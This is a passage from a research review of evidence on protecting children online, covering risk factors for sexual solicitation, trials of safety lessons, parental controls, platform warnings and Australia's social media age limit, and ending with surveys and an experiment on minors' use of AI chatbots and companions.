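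Once other features of the episode were taken into account, these three image offences still scored about a point higher than pressure to provide a picture. Episodes were also worse when there were several offenders, and when the victim had suffered more kinds of victimisation before 13. Whether the offender was an adult or a peer, or a stranger or an acquaintance, made no significant difference. The explicitness of the picture didn't matter either, perhaps because the loss of control or the betrayal hurt more than what the image showed.

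The evidence conflicts on whether earlier victimisation makes online incidents worse. *To tell or not to tell?* (Priebe, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2013) cites an earlier EU Kids Online survey in which children who had met a problem offline found the same problem less harmful online, possibly because they had learned to cope with it. The American study instead counted 15 kinds of mistreatment, including violence and neglect at home. Learning to deal with insults may not prepare a child for a sexual threat.

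Distress at the time is also an incomplete measure of harm. Voluntary sexual contact with a partner at least five years older had the lowest score, at −0.49, although 87 per cent of episodes involved some negative feeling. Half the victims in the early arrest files had loved or felt close to the offender. Such a relationship would score as mild on a questionnaire about fear and anger, even if it did lasting damage.

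### Cause, consequence and blame

Most of this evidence is cross-sectional, and some of the "risky" behaviour was probably a response to what other people did. Of the young people in Ybarra's study who had made rude comments online, 82 per cent said someone else had started it. Among the 77 who had talked about sex with someone they knew only online, 21 believed the person was an adult, and in 15 of those cases the adult had raised the subject. Some conversations counted as risky behaviour by the young person may therefore have been solicitation by an adult.

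Sexting raises a similar problem, because some of its association with harm comes from how the two were measured. It had an odds ratio of 5.7 in Turner and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the highest of any factor in their final model. But several of the offences they counted involve a picture of the victim. An ex-boyfriend can usually share only a picture that someone has taken or sent, and a girl who gives in to pressure for a picture has sexted by the survey's definition.

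Confounding may account for more of the association. An impulsive adolescent might both insult people and reply to strangers, and one with absent parents might have more time to do either. Adjusting for hours online and behavioural problems removes only part of this confounding.

Few studies follow the same young people over time, which would help show whether a trait or behaviour came before the harm. Turner and colleagues cite one from 2020 in which emotional bullying at the start predicted online harassment later. Their own 2023 study partly makes up for the lack of such data by counting only adversity before age 13, when most of the online abuse had not yet happened. But it relies on adults' memories for the order of events, and the risky online behaviour could have come before or after the abuse. In *Cybervictimization and Online Sexual Harassment*, Italian researchers describe their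 study as one of the few to follow online sexual harassment over time separately from harassment in person. They did not measure risky online behaviour, so they could not test whether it came before the harassment.

Reviews have not settled the question either, partly because studies adjust for different factors, which makes their adjusted results hard to combine. The protocol for a planned overview of reviews, *Risk and protective factors for child sexual abuse*, therefore gives preference to unadjusted associations, which are easier to compare but do not account for confounding. *Analysis of selected digital risks as a basis for developing digital hygiene*, a 2026 review, describes younger adolescents and those with little social support or weak safety skills as particularly vulnerable. The point about age fits the evidence on distress better than the evidence on exposure, since older teenagers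 receive more solicitations.

The term "risky behaviour" can be criticised for blaming victims, because it draws attention to what a girl posted or whom she answered rather than to the person who chose to commit the offence. The usual reply is that a child's behaviour can predict harm without making her responsible for it. An adult who solicits a 13-year-old is fully responsible whatever she has done, but people who want to protect her still need to know where such adults find their victims.

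That reply is a sound defence of the research, but advice based on it can still do harm. A young person who has broken a safety rule may expect punishment for reporting what followed. Priebe and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 10- to 13-year-olds in which some kept quiet about cyberbullying for fear of losing their computer. The behaviour may also result from earlier abuse, in which case a lecture about it adds to the harm. Ybarra and colleagues recommend telling young people that many of their peers meet people online, that identities are easy to fake and that they can block someone at any time. This advice still helps a young person who is already talking to a stranger.

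### Why risk factors miss most victims

Even a strong risk factor is a poor way to pick out individuals. Suppose that 5 per cent of young people come to a certain kind of harm, and that a checklist flags the riskiest 10 per cent, whose odds of harm are five times those of everyone else. Among 10,000 young people, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
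| Flagged | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 337 | 8,663 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

About 16 per cent of the flagged young people come to harm, compared with just under 4 per cent of the rest. Two-thirds of the victims still have no flag, because the unflagged group is nine times as large. For the checklist to identify 80 per cent of the victims while flagging the same number of people, the odds ratio would have to be about 60, which is far higher than for any factor in these surveys.

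Real data give much the same result. In Turner and colleagues' 2023 study, among the tenth of participants with the riskiest online behaviour, 47 per cent had experienced online sexual abuse, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. But about 72 per cent of those abused were outside that tenth. In the 2000 survey, Mitchell and colleagues classed young people as troubled if they scored high on a combination of depression, assault and upsetting life events. These young people were nearly twice as likely as others to receive a solicitation, but three-quarters of those who received one had not been classed as troubled.

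A broader warning sign identifies more victims but also produces more false alarms. Chat room use is the clearest example. In 2000, 90 per cent of the young people who received a solicitation used chat rooms, but so did more than half of the whole sample, and most chat room users had received no solicitation.

Risk factors are more useful for deciding where to offer extra help. In the worked example, a counselling service for 1,000 flagged young people would reach 163 of those who come to harm, compared with about 50 if the 1,000 were chosen at random. The 337 who come to harm without being flagged would depend on protections that cover everyone.

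## What trials and evaluations say about protecting children online

Protections that reach every child include school lessons, rules at home, platform settings and legal age limits. Evaluations of them measure different outcomes. After a school lesson, for example, pupils may score better on a quiz, behave differently online or come to harm less often. Only a fall in harm shows that the lesson protected anyone, but harm is the hardest of the three to measure.

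### What safety lessons teach

In 2008, the researchers who conducted the American surveys and arrest studies published advice on prevention, which the Crimes against Children Research Center's *Technology/Internet Victimization* summarises. They wanted lessons aimed at adolescents more than at parents, with frank discussion of romance, sex and independence. Younger adolescents would learn to recognise and avoid advances, while older ones would learn about the pitfalls of relationships with adults and that such relationships are crimes. They also advised schools to spend less time on the dangers of posting personal information and more on how young people interact online, and recommended extra help for adolescents with a history of sexual abuse, concerns about their sexual orientation or a pattern of risk-taking.

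*Youth Internet Safety Education* (Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) compared the messages of 12 programmes with published reviews of the research on each danger. On sexual exploitation, the programmes commonly warned pupils that people online may not be who they claim to be, and told them not to talk to strangers, answer requests for personal information or go to meet an online contact. Finkelhor and colleagues consider this advice inadequate because it overlooks offenders the child already knows and online contacts who no longer seem like strangers. They would prefer sex and relationship education to teach teenagers how to tell whether someone cares about them or is exploiting them.

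This argument is based on how the crimes happen rather than on a trial comparing the two kinds of lesson. It gives good reason to expect that warnings about strangers will fail to protect many victims, but it doesn't show that lessons about relationships would protect them.

The teaching methods were also weak. *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) examined 31 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) on problems such as drug use, risky sex and delinquency. The programmes that worked best let pupils practise skills, addressed known causes of the problem and ran for enough sessions. The same researchers looked at four internet safety programmes and found that they did not typically teach in this way. Almost half of young Americans reported having had internet safety lessons at school.

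### Two trials in schools

Google's Be Internet Awesome has five lessons and several online games for children aged about 8 to 12. In the 2018–2019 school year, researchers randomly assigned American elementary schools to teach it or to wait, and analysed answers from 1,072 pupils at 14 schools. Six to twelve weeks after the course, pupils who had taken it had about twice the odds of knowing what "catfishing" and "digital footprint" meant. They also felt more confident about handling problems online. But they were no more careful about privacy, no more civil online and no more likely to ask a parent for help. Their odds of harassing others were almost twice those of pupils at the waiting schools, though chance could explain that difference.

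The trial could have missed modest benefits, because many of the children did not yet post anything online and the two groups of schools differed at the start. It did not measure solicitation.

In *Growing up without violence (GWV)*, Kiss, Leal and colleagues (2026) tested a Brazilian school programme against sexual abuse and exploitation. They randomly assigned 60 schools and later surveyed 2,139 pupils aged 12 to 17. Pupils in the programme schools scored 7.33 out of 12 on recognising abuse, and those in the other schools scored 7.21. After adjustment the difference was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.23), so the programme probably raised the average score by no more than a quarter of a point. Knowledge of online sexual risks and willingness to seek help did not improve either.

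Many pupils probably never had the lessons. Negotiations with the authorities had cut the time for teaching from eight months to three, and on average fewer than two teachers per school attended the training. About 27 per cent of pupils recalled a class on preventing sexual abuse, both in schools with the programme and in schools without it. The result is strong evidence against this way of delivering the programme but much weaker evidence against its content. Kiss and colleagues did not test whether abuse became less common.

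### Short lessons on grooming

Some Spanish researchers have tested lessons that deal only with grooming. Gámez-Guadix, Román and colleagues (2021) tried one with 395 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and measured only their beliefs. Those who took it held fewer misconceptions, such as the idea that only girls are victims.

Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix then tested whether a version of that lesson changed behaviour (*A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents*, 2022). They recruited 856 pupils aged 11 to 17 at five schools in the Basque Country and randomly assigned individuals within each class to one of two groups. One group spent about 40 minutes at a computer learning about grooming by watching videos, reading accounts by other adolescents and writing down what they would say to someone their own age in the same situation. The control group took a lesson of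 similar length on coping with online aggression by peers.

Three and six months later, pupils reported whether adults had solicited them and whether they had interacted sexually with an adult. In the control group, pupils who reported more solicitation also reported more sexual interaction, with a coefficient of 0.23. In the grooming group, the coefficient was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. The lesson therefore seems to have made pupils less likely to respond when an adult approached them. Calvete and colleagues did not test whether it reduced the number of approaches, and a lesson for victims is unlikely to change how many adults make them.

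This is the most direct evidence for any lesson against grooming, but it has limits. The result depends on a small group, because only 6 to 7 per cent of pupils, or roughly 60 at most in any one survey, reported sexual interactions with adults. All the answers were self-reported, and pupils who had just learned that responding was dangerous may have been less willing to admit doing it. The trial was also designed mainly to test the control lesson.

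One of the videos showed a man in his thirties who pretends to be a boy, befriends a 14-year-old girl and abuses her when they meet. Finkelhor and colleagues would call this case atypical. But the lesson also covered the harm of relationships between adults and minors, and the trial cannot show which part helped.

A lesson can affect grooming without mentioning it. *Effects of a Brief Preventive Intervention in Cyberbullying and Grooming in Adolescents* (Calvete, Cortazar and colleagues, 2021) reports two pilot studies of a session that combined self-affirmation with the idea that people can change. The session also weakened the link between solicitation and sexual responses to adults. The control lesson in the 2022 trial taught a similar idea about change, yet the link remained strong in that group. Because the two lessons differed, this result doesn't refute the pilots, but it is a reason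 for caution.

The evidence for longer courses is weaker. Safety.net is a Spanish course of 16 one-hour sessions on eight online problems, including grooming, bullying and gambling. *Efficacy of a multi-risk internet prevention program* (Ortega-Barón, Machimbarrena and colleagues, 2024) compared 450 pupils who took the course with 276 who did not, all aged 11 to 14. On a 30-point scale of solicitation by adults and sexual interaction with them, the average score fell from 0.49 to 0.29 among those who took the course and rose from 0.27 to 0.44 among the others.

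This effect was small and barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested ten outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also could not assign pupils at random. The course group started with the higher score, and unusually high scores tend to drop without any intervention. Because the scale combines what adults did with how pupils responded, it's unclear which changed. An earlier pilot, *Safety.Net*, also found a small effect on grooming, with 120 pupils on the course and 45 in the control group.

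Pupils' knowledge also improved on the longer course. The share who correctly rejected a false definition of online grooming rose from 6 per cent to 31 per cent. Most pupils still did not reject it after 16 hours of lessons that included a session on grooming.

### Programmes that teach general skills

The best evidence that education can reduce online victimisation comes from anti-bullying programmes. Finkelhor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these programmes reduced cyberbullying victimisation by about 15 per cent and perpetration by 10 to 15 per cent. Another meta-analysis they cite found that about 15 per cent of young people are victims of cyberbullying. If both figures hold, a programme would spare roughly two in every hundred pupils from cyberbullying.

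Most of the programmes in the first meta-analysis dealt with bullying in general, and cyberbullying was only one part. Such programmes can also change a school's culture and how closely staff supervise pupils. It is unclear whether lessons about cyberbullying alone would work as well. A general approach makes sense because the same conflicts often occur both online and offline. In one American study, two-thirds of online harassment episodes were connected to something that happened offline.

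Finkelhor extended this argument to other online dangers in a 2014 commentary, which NetFamilyNews describes. He favoured lessons in life skills, social interaction, emotional intelligence and media literacy over specialist internet safety training. Technical advice quickly goes out of date, and young people are especially sceptical of adults' expertise about the internet. Internet safety lessons may also take time away from programmes that have been tested for years.

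General programmes can fail as well. In a randomised trial with 1,764 pupils at seven schools, Dat-e Adolescence, a Spanish programme against dating violence, did not reduce physical, psychological or online aggression between partners, or the number of victims. So although anti-bullying programmes have succeeded, a relationship course may not protect a 14-year-old from an adult she trusts.

### Parents, filters and default settings

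Parental mediation means everything parents do about a child's technology use, from conversation to restriction and monitoring. Its effects are hard to establish from surveys. Parents may tighten the rules after something goes wrong, which could explain why the 2000 survey found no benefit from rules or filters. Conversation, by contrast, may seem to reduce trouble even if it has no effect, because parents find it easier to talk with a child who is doing well.

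Filters are poorly suited to preventing grooming because they mainly block websites and images. A friendly message on a permitted app gives them nothing to block, and they may not block the conversation even after it turns sexual. Monitoring software could show a parent the messages, but this protects the child only if the parent reads them and responds in a way that helps.

*The Kids Are Online* (Luria and Bhatia, 2025) reports on a symposium of 23 academics, campaigners and American officials held by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Participants warned that parental controls could backfire in unsupportive families, for example by cutting off a gay teenager's access to information. They pointed to recent research that favours building young people's resilience over restricting them.

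The participants agreed that safer default settings, such as private accounts, could protect young users. This was expert opinion, not a measured effect, but the reasoning is sound. A default requires no action from the child or the parent, so it can also help children whose parents pay little attention. An app that stops unknown adults from messaging minors interrupts the first step in many cases of grooming, but this doesn't protect children from classmates or relatives, or in conversations that have already moved to another app.

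Default settings for minors also depend on the app identifying which users are minors. Luria and Bhatia cite a 2022 Ofcom study in which about a fifth of 8- to 17-year-olds were listed as adults on their online accounts because they had given a false year of birth.

Reporting tools work only if a young person decides to use them, and many who receive a solicitation tell nobody. Companies could show how often minors use these tools and what happens after a report, but participants at the symposium said outside researchers lacked this kind of data.

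### Warnings to users at high risk

One company allowed a large experiment on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through avatars. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes a model that used patterns of contact between users, not the content of their messages, to estimate who was likely to break the rules on grooming-related behaviour or be targeted by someone who did. These rules cover sexual remarks, requests for sexual pictures, attempts to arrange a date and the exchange of personal information.

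The researchers randomly divided users into two groups and identified more than 24,000 at high risk. The high-risk users in one group received a message saying that they were using the app in a similar way to people who had got into trouble. It reminded them not to exchange contact details, arrange meetings or send pictures of themselves. The table shows how much lower the rates were among women who received the message than among women in the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

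| Days after the message | Violations by women (% lower) | Violations against women in avatar chat (% lower) | Violations against women in direct messages (% lower) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–14 | 22* | 11* | 26* |
| 15–28 | 16* | 11* | 17 |
| 29–56 | 11* | 4 | 4 |
| 57–84 | 14* | 8* | 18 |
| 85–112 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A "violation" by a woman could be a girl sending a picture because a man pressured her, so the first column may partly reflect fewer victims. Women who received the message also used the app slightly less at night, when most violations occurred. Men's behaviour did not change significantly. Since most offenders are men, the warning probably helped potential victims protect themselves more than it deterred offenders.

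The reminder contained much the same rules that Finkelhor and colleagues find inadequate when taught in classrooms. It may have worked better because it reached people whose behaviour already looked risky. Its effect weakened with repetition. A second reminder reduced women's violations for about four weeks, and a third had no detectable effect.

These results cover adults as well as minors. Teenagers made up about 65 per cent of users in an earlier survey, but the average avatar age in the trial was about 23, and the researchers had to infer age and sex from the avatars. They counted only violations that moderators had found, and some users may have moved their conversations elsewhere. Takano works for CyberAgent, the company behind the app.

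### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The first evaluations found that most children were still using the platforms three months later.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before Australia's social media ban for under-16s and again three months after it took effect. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 per cent had used someone else's account.

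Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The rule didn't apply to the oldest group, so their use is a rough guide to what might have happened without it. The rule may have reduced use among 14- and 15-year-olds by a little more than the slight fall in their figures, although use could have changed differently across the age groups even without the rule.

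eSafety, the national regulator, found a clearer change in accounts than in use. The share of children with an account fell from 52 to 42 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), but more than eight in ten were still on social media. Most 10- to 15-year-olds used it as often as before, and parents knew less about what they did there, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports.

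The fall in accounts may matter more for contact with strangers than the total number of users, because a child who watches videos without logging in is harder to message privately. But a child with a fake adult account may lose the protections that a platform gives minors, and one whose parents don't know about the account may find it harder to ask for help. The published figures measure use and evasion, so they can't show whether fewer adults contacted children or whether harm fell.

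eSafety blamed the platforms for failing to carry out effective age checks. As the body responsible for the rule, it has an interest in that explanation, but the Newcastle findings support it, since many of the checks only asked children how old they were. The government compared the rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age can reduce harm even if many teenagers still drink. Showing that the social media rule does the same would require measuring harm.

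A ban might also push children towards other products. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. Most children had kept using social media, so few had a reason to look for a replacement.

### Why strong evidence is scarce

Serious harm is too rare for most trials to detect a change in it. In the 2010 American survey, 3 per cent of young people had received an aggressive solicitation in the past year. If a lesson reduced that by a fifth, to 2.4 per cent, a trial would need about 23,000 young people, split evenly between two groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. A trial with 856 pupils would be expected to produce about 13 cases in the group without the lesson and 10 in the group with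 it, and a difference of three could easily arise by chance.

Trials that assign whole schools need even more participants, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. Kiss and colleagues planned for more than four times as many pupils as a trial of unrelated individuals would have needed. Researchers therefore often measure knowledge or intentions, which vary enough to show an effect in a smaller sample.

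Platforms have enough users for a large trial, but they control the data. Takano and colleagues could run their trial because the company took part, but they still could not read the messages to distinguish offenders from victims. A company can also choose which measures to test and whether to publish the results.

Governments and companies often introduce several protections at once, which is partly why nobody can say what reduced solicitation in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Australia's rule took effect everywhere on the same day, leaving no comparable group of under-16s without it. Introducing the rule in randomly chosen regions first would have made its effect easier to identify.

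### How the measures compare

The table ranks measures by how well the evidence supports a protective effect. A measure near the bottom could still prove more useful than one near the top.

| Measure | Strongest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General anti-bullying programmes | Pooled evaluations | About 15 per cent less cyberbullying victimisation |
| Warnings to high-risk users | One large randomised trial | Fewer violations by and against women, no clear effect on men |
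| Short lessons on grooming | One randomised trial with 856 pupils | Fewer sexual responses to adults, by pupils' own account |
| Long courses on many online risks | Comparison without random assignment | Small fall in a combined score for solicitation and response |
| Age limits for social media | Surveys before and after | Fewer accounts, little change in use |
| Private accounts by default | Expert opinion | Experts expect a benefit |
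| Household rules and filters | Survey at one point in time | No link with solicitation |

Very few measures have strictly been shown not to work. The Brazilian programme comes closest, because its trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average gain in knowledge from the programme as schools delivered it. The trial of Be Internet Awesome found no change in behaviour but could have missed a modest one. The survey result on household rules and filters is even weaker evidence that they don't work.

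Finkelhor and colleagues called for research on how to build online safety into relationship education, and neither of the Spanish grooming studies compared such lessons with warnings about strangers. The Spanish questionnaire covered sexual contact with adults, so a boy who sent a picture to a blackmailer posing as a girl his own age might have answered no to every question. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the lesson would protect him.

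## What surveys and experiments show about young users of AI companions

There are many surveys of minors who talk to chatbots, but very few experiments. The surveys show how many young people take personal matters to a chatbot and which of them do so most often. There is much less evidence on what happens to them afterwards, and most of it comes from adults.

### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

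By the age of 11, most American children have used a chatbot. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 67 per cent had used one. It also surveyed another 1,211 children about their free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's summary of that survey, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), reports that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds, 55 per cent of 11-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

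The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, as Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports. According to AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, 64 per cent had used a chatbot and 28 per cent used one every day.

Surveys of AI companion use produce very different results depending on how they define a companion. The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reports that 72 per cent of teenagers had used one at least once by 2025. Robb's *AI Companions Presentation* shows the definition that participants read, which said that people can use AI companions to chat about their day, talk through feelings, design a digital companion or role-play with fictional characters. The definition excluded homework helpers and assistants that only answer questions. A teenager who had once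 told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes.

Pew's result from the same year suggests that many did. An AI companion is a kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who have used a companion cannot be larger than the share who have used any chatbot. Yet the reported figures are 72 per cent for companions and 64 per cent for chatbots, a gap that must come from differences in wording or sampling. About one in three teenagers in the 2025 survey had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, and even that group included people who had only practised a conversation.

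Three other large surveys covered support. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 pupils at 21 schools and school districts that take part in its programmes. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a study of 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought mental health advice from a chatbot.

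| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Had used an AI companion, broadly defined | Americans aged 13 to 17, 2025 | 72 |
| Had used a chatbot | Americans aged 9 to 17, 2026 | 67 |
| Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Pupils in the Jed Foundation's programmes | nearly 60 |
| Had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | American AI users aged 9 to 17, 2026 | 37 |
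| Had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | Ontario pupils, 2025–2026 | 21 |
| Had sought mental health advice from a chatbot | Americans aged 12 to 21, 2026 | 19.2 |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least weekly | American AI users aged 9 to 17, 2026 | 13 |
| Talked to AI for companionship | Pupils in the Jed Foundation's programmes | over 10 |
| Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | Americans aged 9 to 17, 2026 | 5 |

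The "nearly 60 per cent" figure is the easiest of these to misread. It records the mood in which pupils used AI, so a pupil who asked for help with an essay while stressed about it might well have said yes. Only a little over a tenth of the same pupils talked to AI for companionship. The Jed Foundation's sample also came from schools that had joined a mental health programme, and these may differ from other schools.

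The last row comes closest to measuring a preference for chatbots over people. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56 per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent chose a friend, and 5 per cent, or about one child in a class of 20, chose a chatbot.

According to The Washington Times (2026), the RAND figure of 19.2 per cent represents about 8.2 million people and was up from 13.1 per cent in a similar survey a year earlier. Both surveys included adults aged 18 to 21, so neither gives a rate for minors alone. Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* reports that the earlier survey sampled 1,058 people. Of those in the newer survey who sought such advice, over 40 per cent did so at least monthly and about 63 per cent had told nobody, according to a summary on the website Puresource News.

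People who don't tell anyone about a chatbot conversation aren't necessarily hiding it. Someone who asks one question about sleep has little reason to mention it. But if most of these conversations stay private, a parent or school counsellor cannot count on hearing about the serious ones. Young people in the 2000 survey also tended not to tell anyone about sexual solicitations.

Teenagers' reasons for using chatbots vary by country and sex. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in late 2025 for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. In the United States, 30 per cent said they often used chatbots to socialise, compared with 34 per cent in Brazil and 13 per cent in France. Among the Americans, 46 per cent of boys saw a chatbot as a potential friend, compared with 33 per cent of girls. Boys also role-played with chatbots more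 often. Adults could overlook many of the boys who use chatbots socially if they worry mainly about girls, as the evidence on sexual solicitation would suggest.

Young people can use AI often without being strongly attached to it. Only 11 per cent of teenagers who used AI in their free time said they enjoyed it "a lot", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of all the screen media in the survey. When the researchers asked young people which single platform they could not live without, 4 per cent named ChatGPT, while 32 per cent of teenagers named YouTube.

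### Which young people rely on chatbots

Emotional reliance means habitually depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that does some harm to the user's other relationships or functioning. Surveys seldom measure that harm. Common Sense Media used three questions to look for signs of "AI dependency": whether it would be hard to go a month without AI, whether homework was difficult without it, and whether AI sometimes seemed to understand the child better than most people do. Of the children who used AI, 29 per cent gave at least one answer that suggested dependency. This could include children whose only sign was difficulty with homework. Only the third question concerns emotion, and 11 per cent said yes to it.

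Among children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22 per cent felt that AI sometimes understood them better than most people, compared with 8 per cent of those who found it easy. Fourteen per cent of children who often felt lonely would choose a chatbot first for talking about feelings, compared with 3 per cent of those who were hardly ever lonely. So would 16 per cent of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2 per cent of the happiest. Most of the lonely and unhappy children would still go to a person.

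Frequent users of any kind of AI were more likely to feel lonely. Among daily users, 54 per cent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users were older on average, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Common Sense Media notes that a single survey cannot establish whether AI use caused loneliness or the reverse.

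The Jed Foundation found a similar pattern for more serious problems. Pupils who used AI for emotional support, advice or company, or when they felt bad, were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The link concerns these particular uses, although the heading of the charity's announcement of the full results, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), could suggest that ordinary chatbot use is dangerous. Distress is an obvious reason to use AI in these ways, and a history of suicidal thoughts may predate a pupil's first use of a chatbot. The finding is good evidence that many vulnerable pupils are talking to chatbots, but it doesn't show how many became vulnerable by doing so.

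The Ontario study supports the same reading with a much larger sample. The 8,408 pupils who had turned to AI for help with feelings or relationships were much more likely than others to have clinical-level difficulties, according to the University of Ottawa. A sample that large makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the difficulties or the AI use came first.

Some young people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else. The research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12 per cent had used generative AI for mental health support. Of these, 65 per cent said they had no one they trusted to confide in, according to The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care*. Young people were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI this way if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help,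 or if they did not know that professional help was available.

These percentages describe few people, since 12 per cent of 1,300 is 156. The number is smaller if the 12 per cent refers only to respondents with mental health struggles, as The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) states. The 65 per cent could therefore easily be off by seven or eight points. It is also based on the reason users gave, which helps explain their choice but does not show that having a confidant would have kept them away from the chatbot.

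Surgo Health also sorted respondents into groups by their attitudes and habits. Two of these groups ranked next to each other in how often they used AI, but one (about 9 per cent of respondents) was emotionally vulnerable and used it for connection and coping, while the other (about 10 per cent) was optimistic and used it to learn and make things. A limit on hours of use would treat the two groups much alike.

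Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, expects the reason for using a chatbot to matter in the same way among schoolchildren. In UNC's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI* (2025), she suspected that pupils who are lonely at school and turn to a chatbot for friendship or romance would have poorer mental health than those who use one to learn. She also considered 10- to 14-year-olds the most vulnerable to online threats, because they can get around their parents' limits but often lack the skills to cope with what they find. A one-time survey would not be enough to confirm these expectations.

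The figures on age only partly fit her concern. Among children who used AI, 48 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 9 to 12. In the Jed Foundation's sample, however, middle school pupils were more likely than high school pupils to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely. In research on sexual solicitation, older teenagers received more of it, but younger children were more often distressed by it. No chatbot survey has yet separated exposure from harm as clearly as that research did.

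### An experiment on relational style

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested whether the way a chatbot writes makes young people feel closer to it. Surveys cannot show this, because users choose their own chatbots. The study recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

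In one conversation, the chatbot replied in a relational style. It used the first person, expressed hurt on the pupil's behalf and made promises such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other conversation, which the researchers called transparent, the chatbot was supportive but more impersonal. It mentioned that AI does not experience feelings and referred to what many students go through. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to speak to the group again, and the conversations were almost the same length.

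The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating by adolescents | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The researchers found that all the differences except the last were statistically significant. The largest gap was in emotional closeness, and it came from comparing fewer than 180 words of text on each side.

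Adolescents probably found the transparent chatbot a little less helpful, although its average rating of 3.88 out of 5 is still good. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but the gap in helpfulness (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which did count as significant. The researchers' models adjusted for characteristics such as age. In a plain comparison of the two helpfulness averages, the difference is at least three times its standard error, however closely each adolescent's two ratings agreed, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

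Sixty-seven per cent of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, 14 per cent preferred the transparent one and 19 per cent liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who wanted neither and four who were unsure. Parents were more cautious, and 29 per cent preferred the transparent chatbot. But 53 per cent of parents still preferred the relational one, so parents' own preferences would not reliably steer children away from it.

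The researchers then compared adolescents by the style they had chosen, using scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference population. Those who preferred the relational chatbot scored higher than those who preferred the transparent one for anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6), and their parents rated their family relationships as worse (46.6 against 51.9). Their relationships with peers were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

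Two-thirds of the adolescents chose the relational style, and their average anxiety was close to that of the reference population. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were unusually calm. Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but this is true only in comparison with that calmer group. Liking a warm chatbot is therefore normal at this age and would be a poor way to identify the adolescents who need help.

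The experiment is good evidence that style affects first impressions, but it did not measure reliance, since nobody talked to a chatbot. The chatbots in the two conversations also differed in several ways. One was warm and never mentioned being an AI, while the other was cooler and did, so the results cannot show which difference mattered, or how adolescents would respond to a warm chatbot that also reminded them it had no feelings. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which people felt a stronger bond with a relational chatbot after a week of conversations, which suggests that the effect does not disappear as soon as people get used to the style.

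### What studies of adults add

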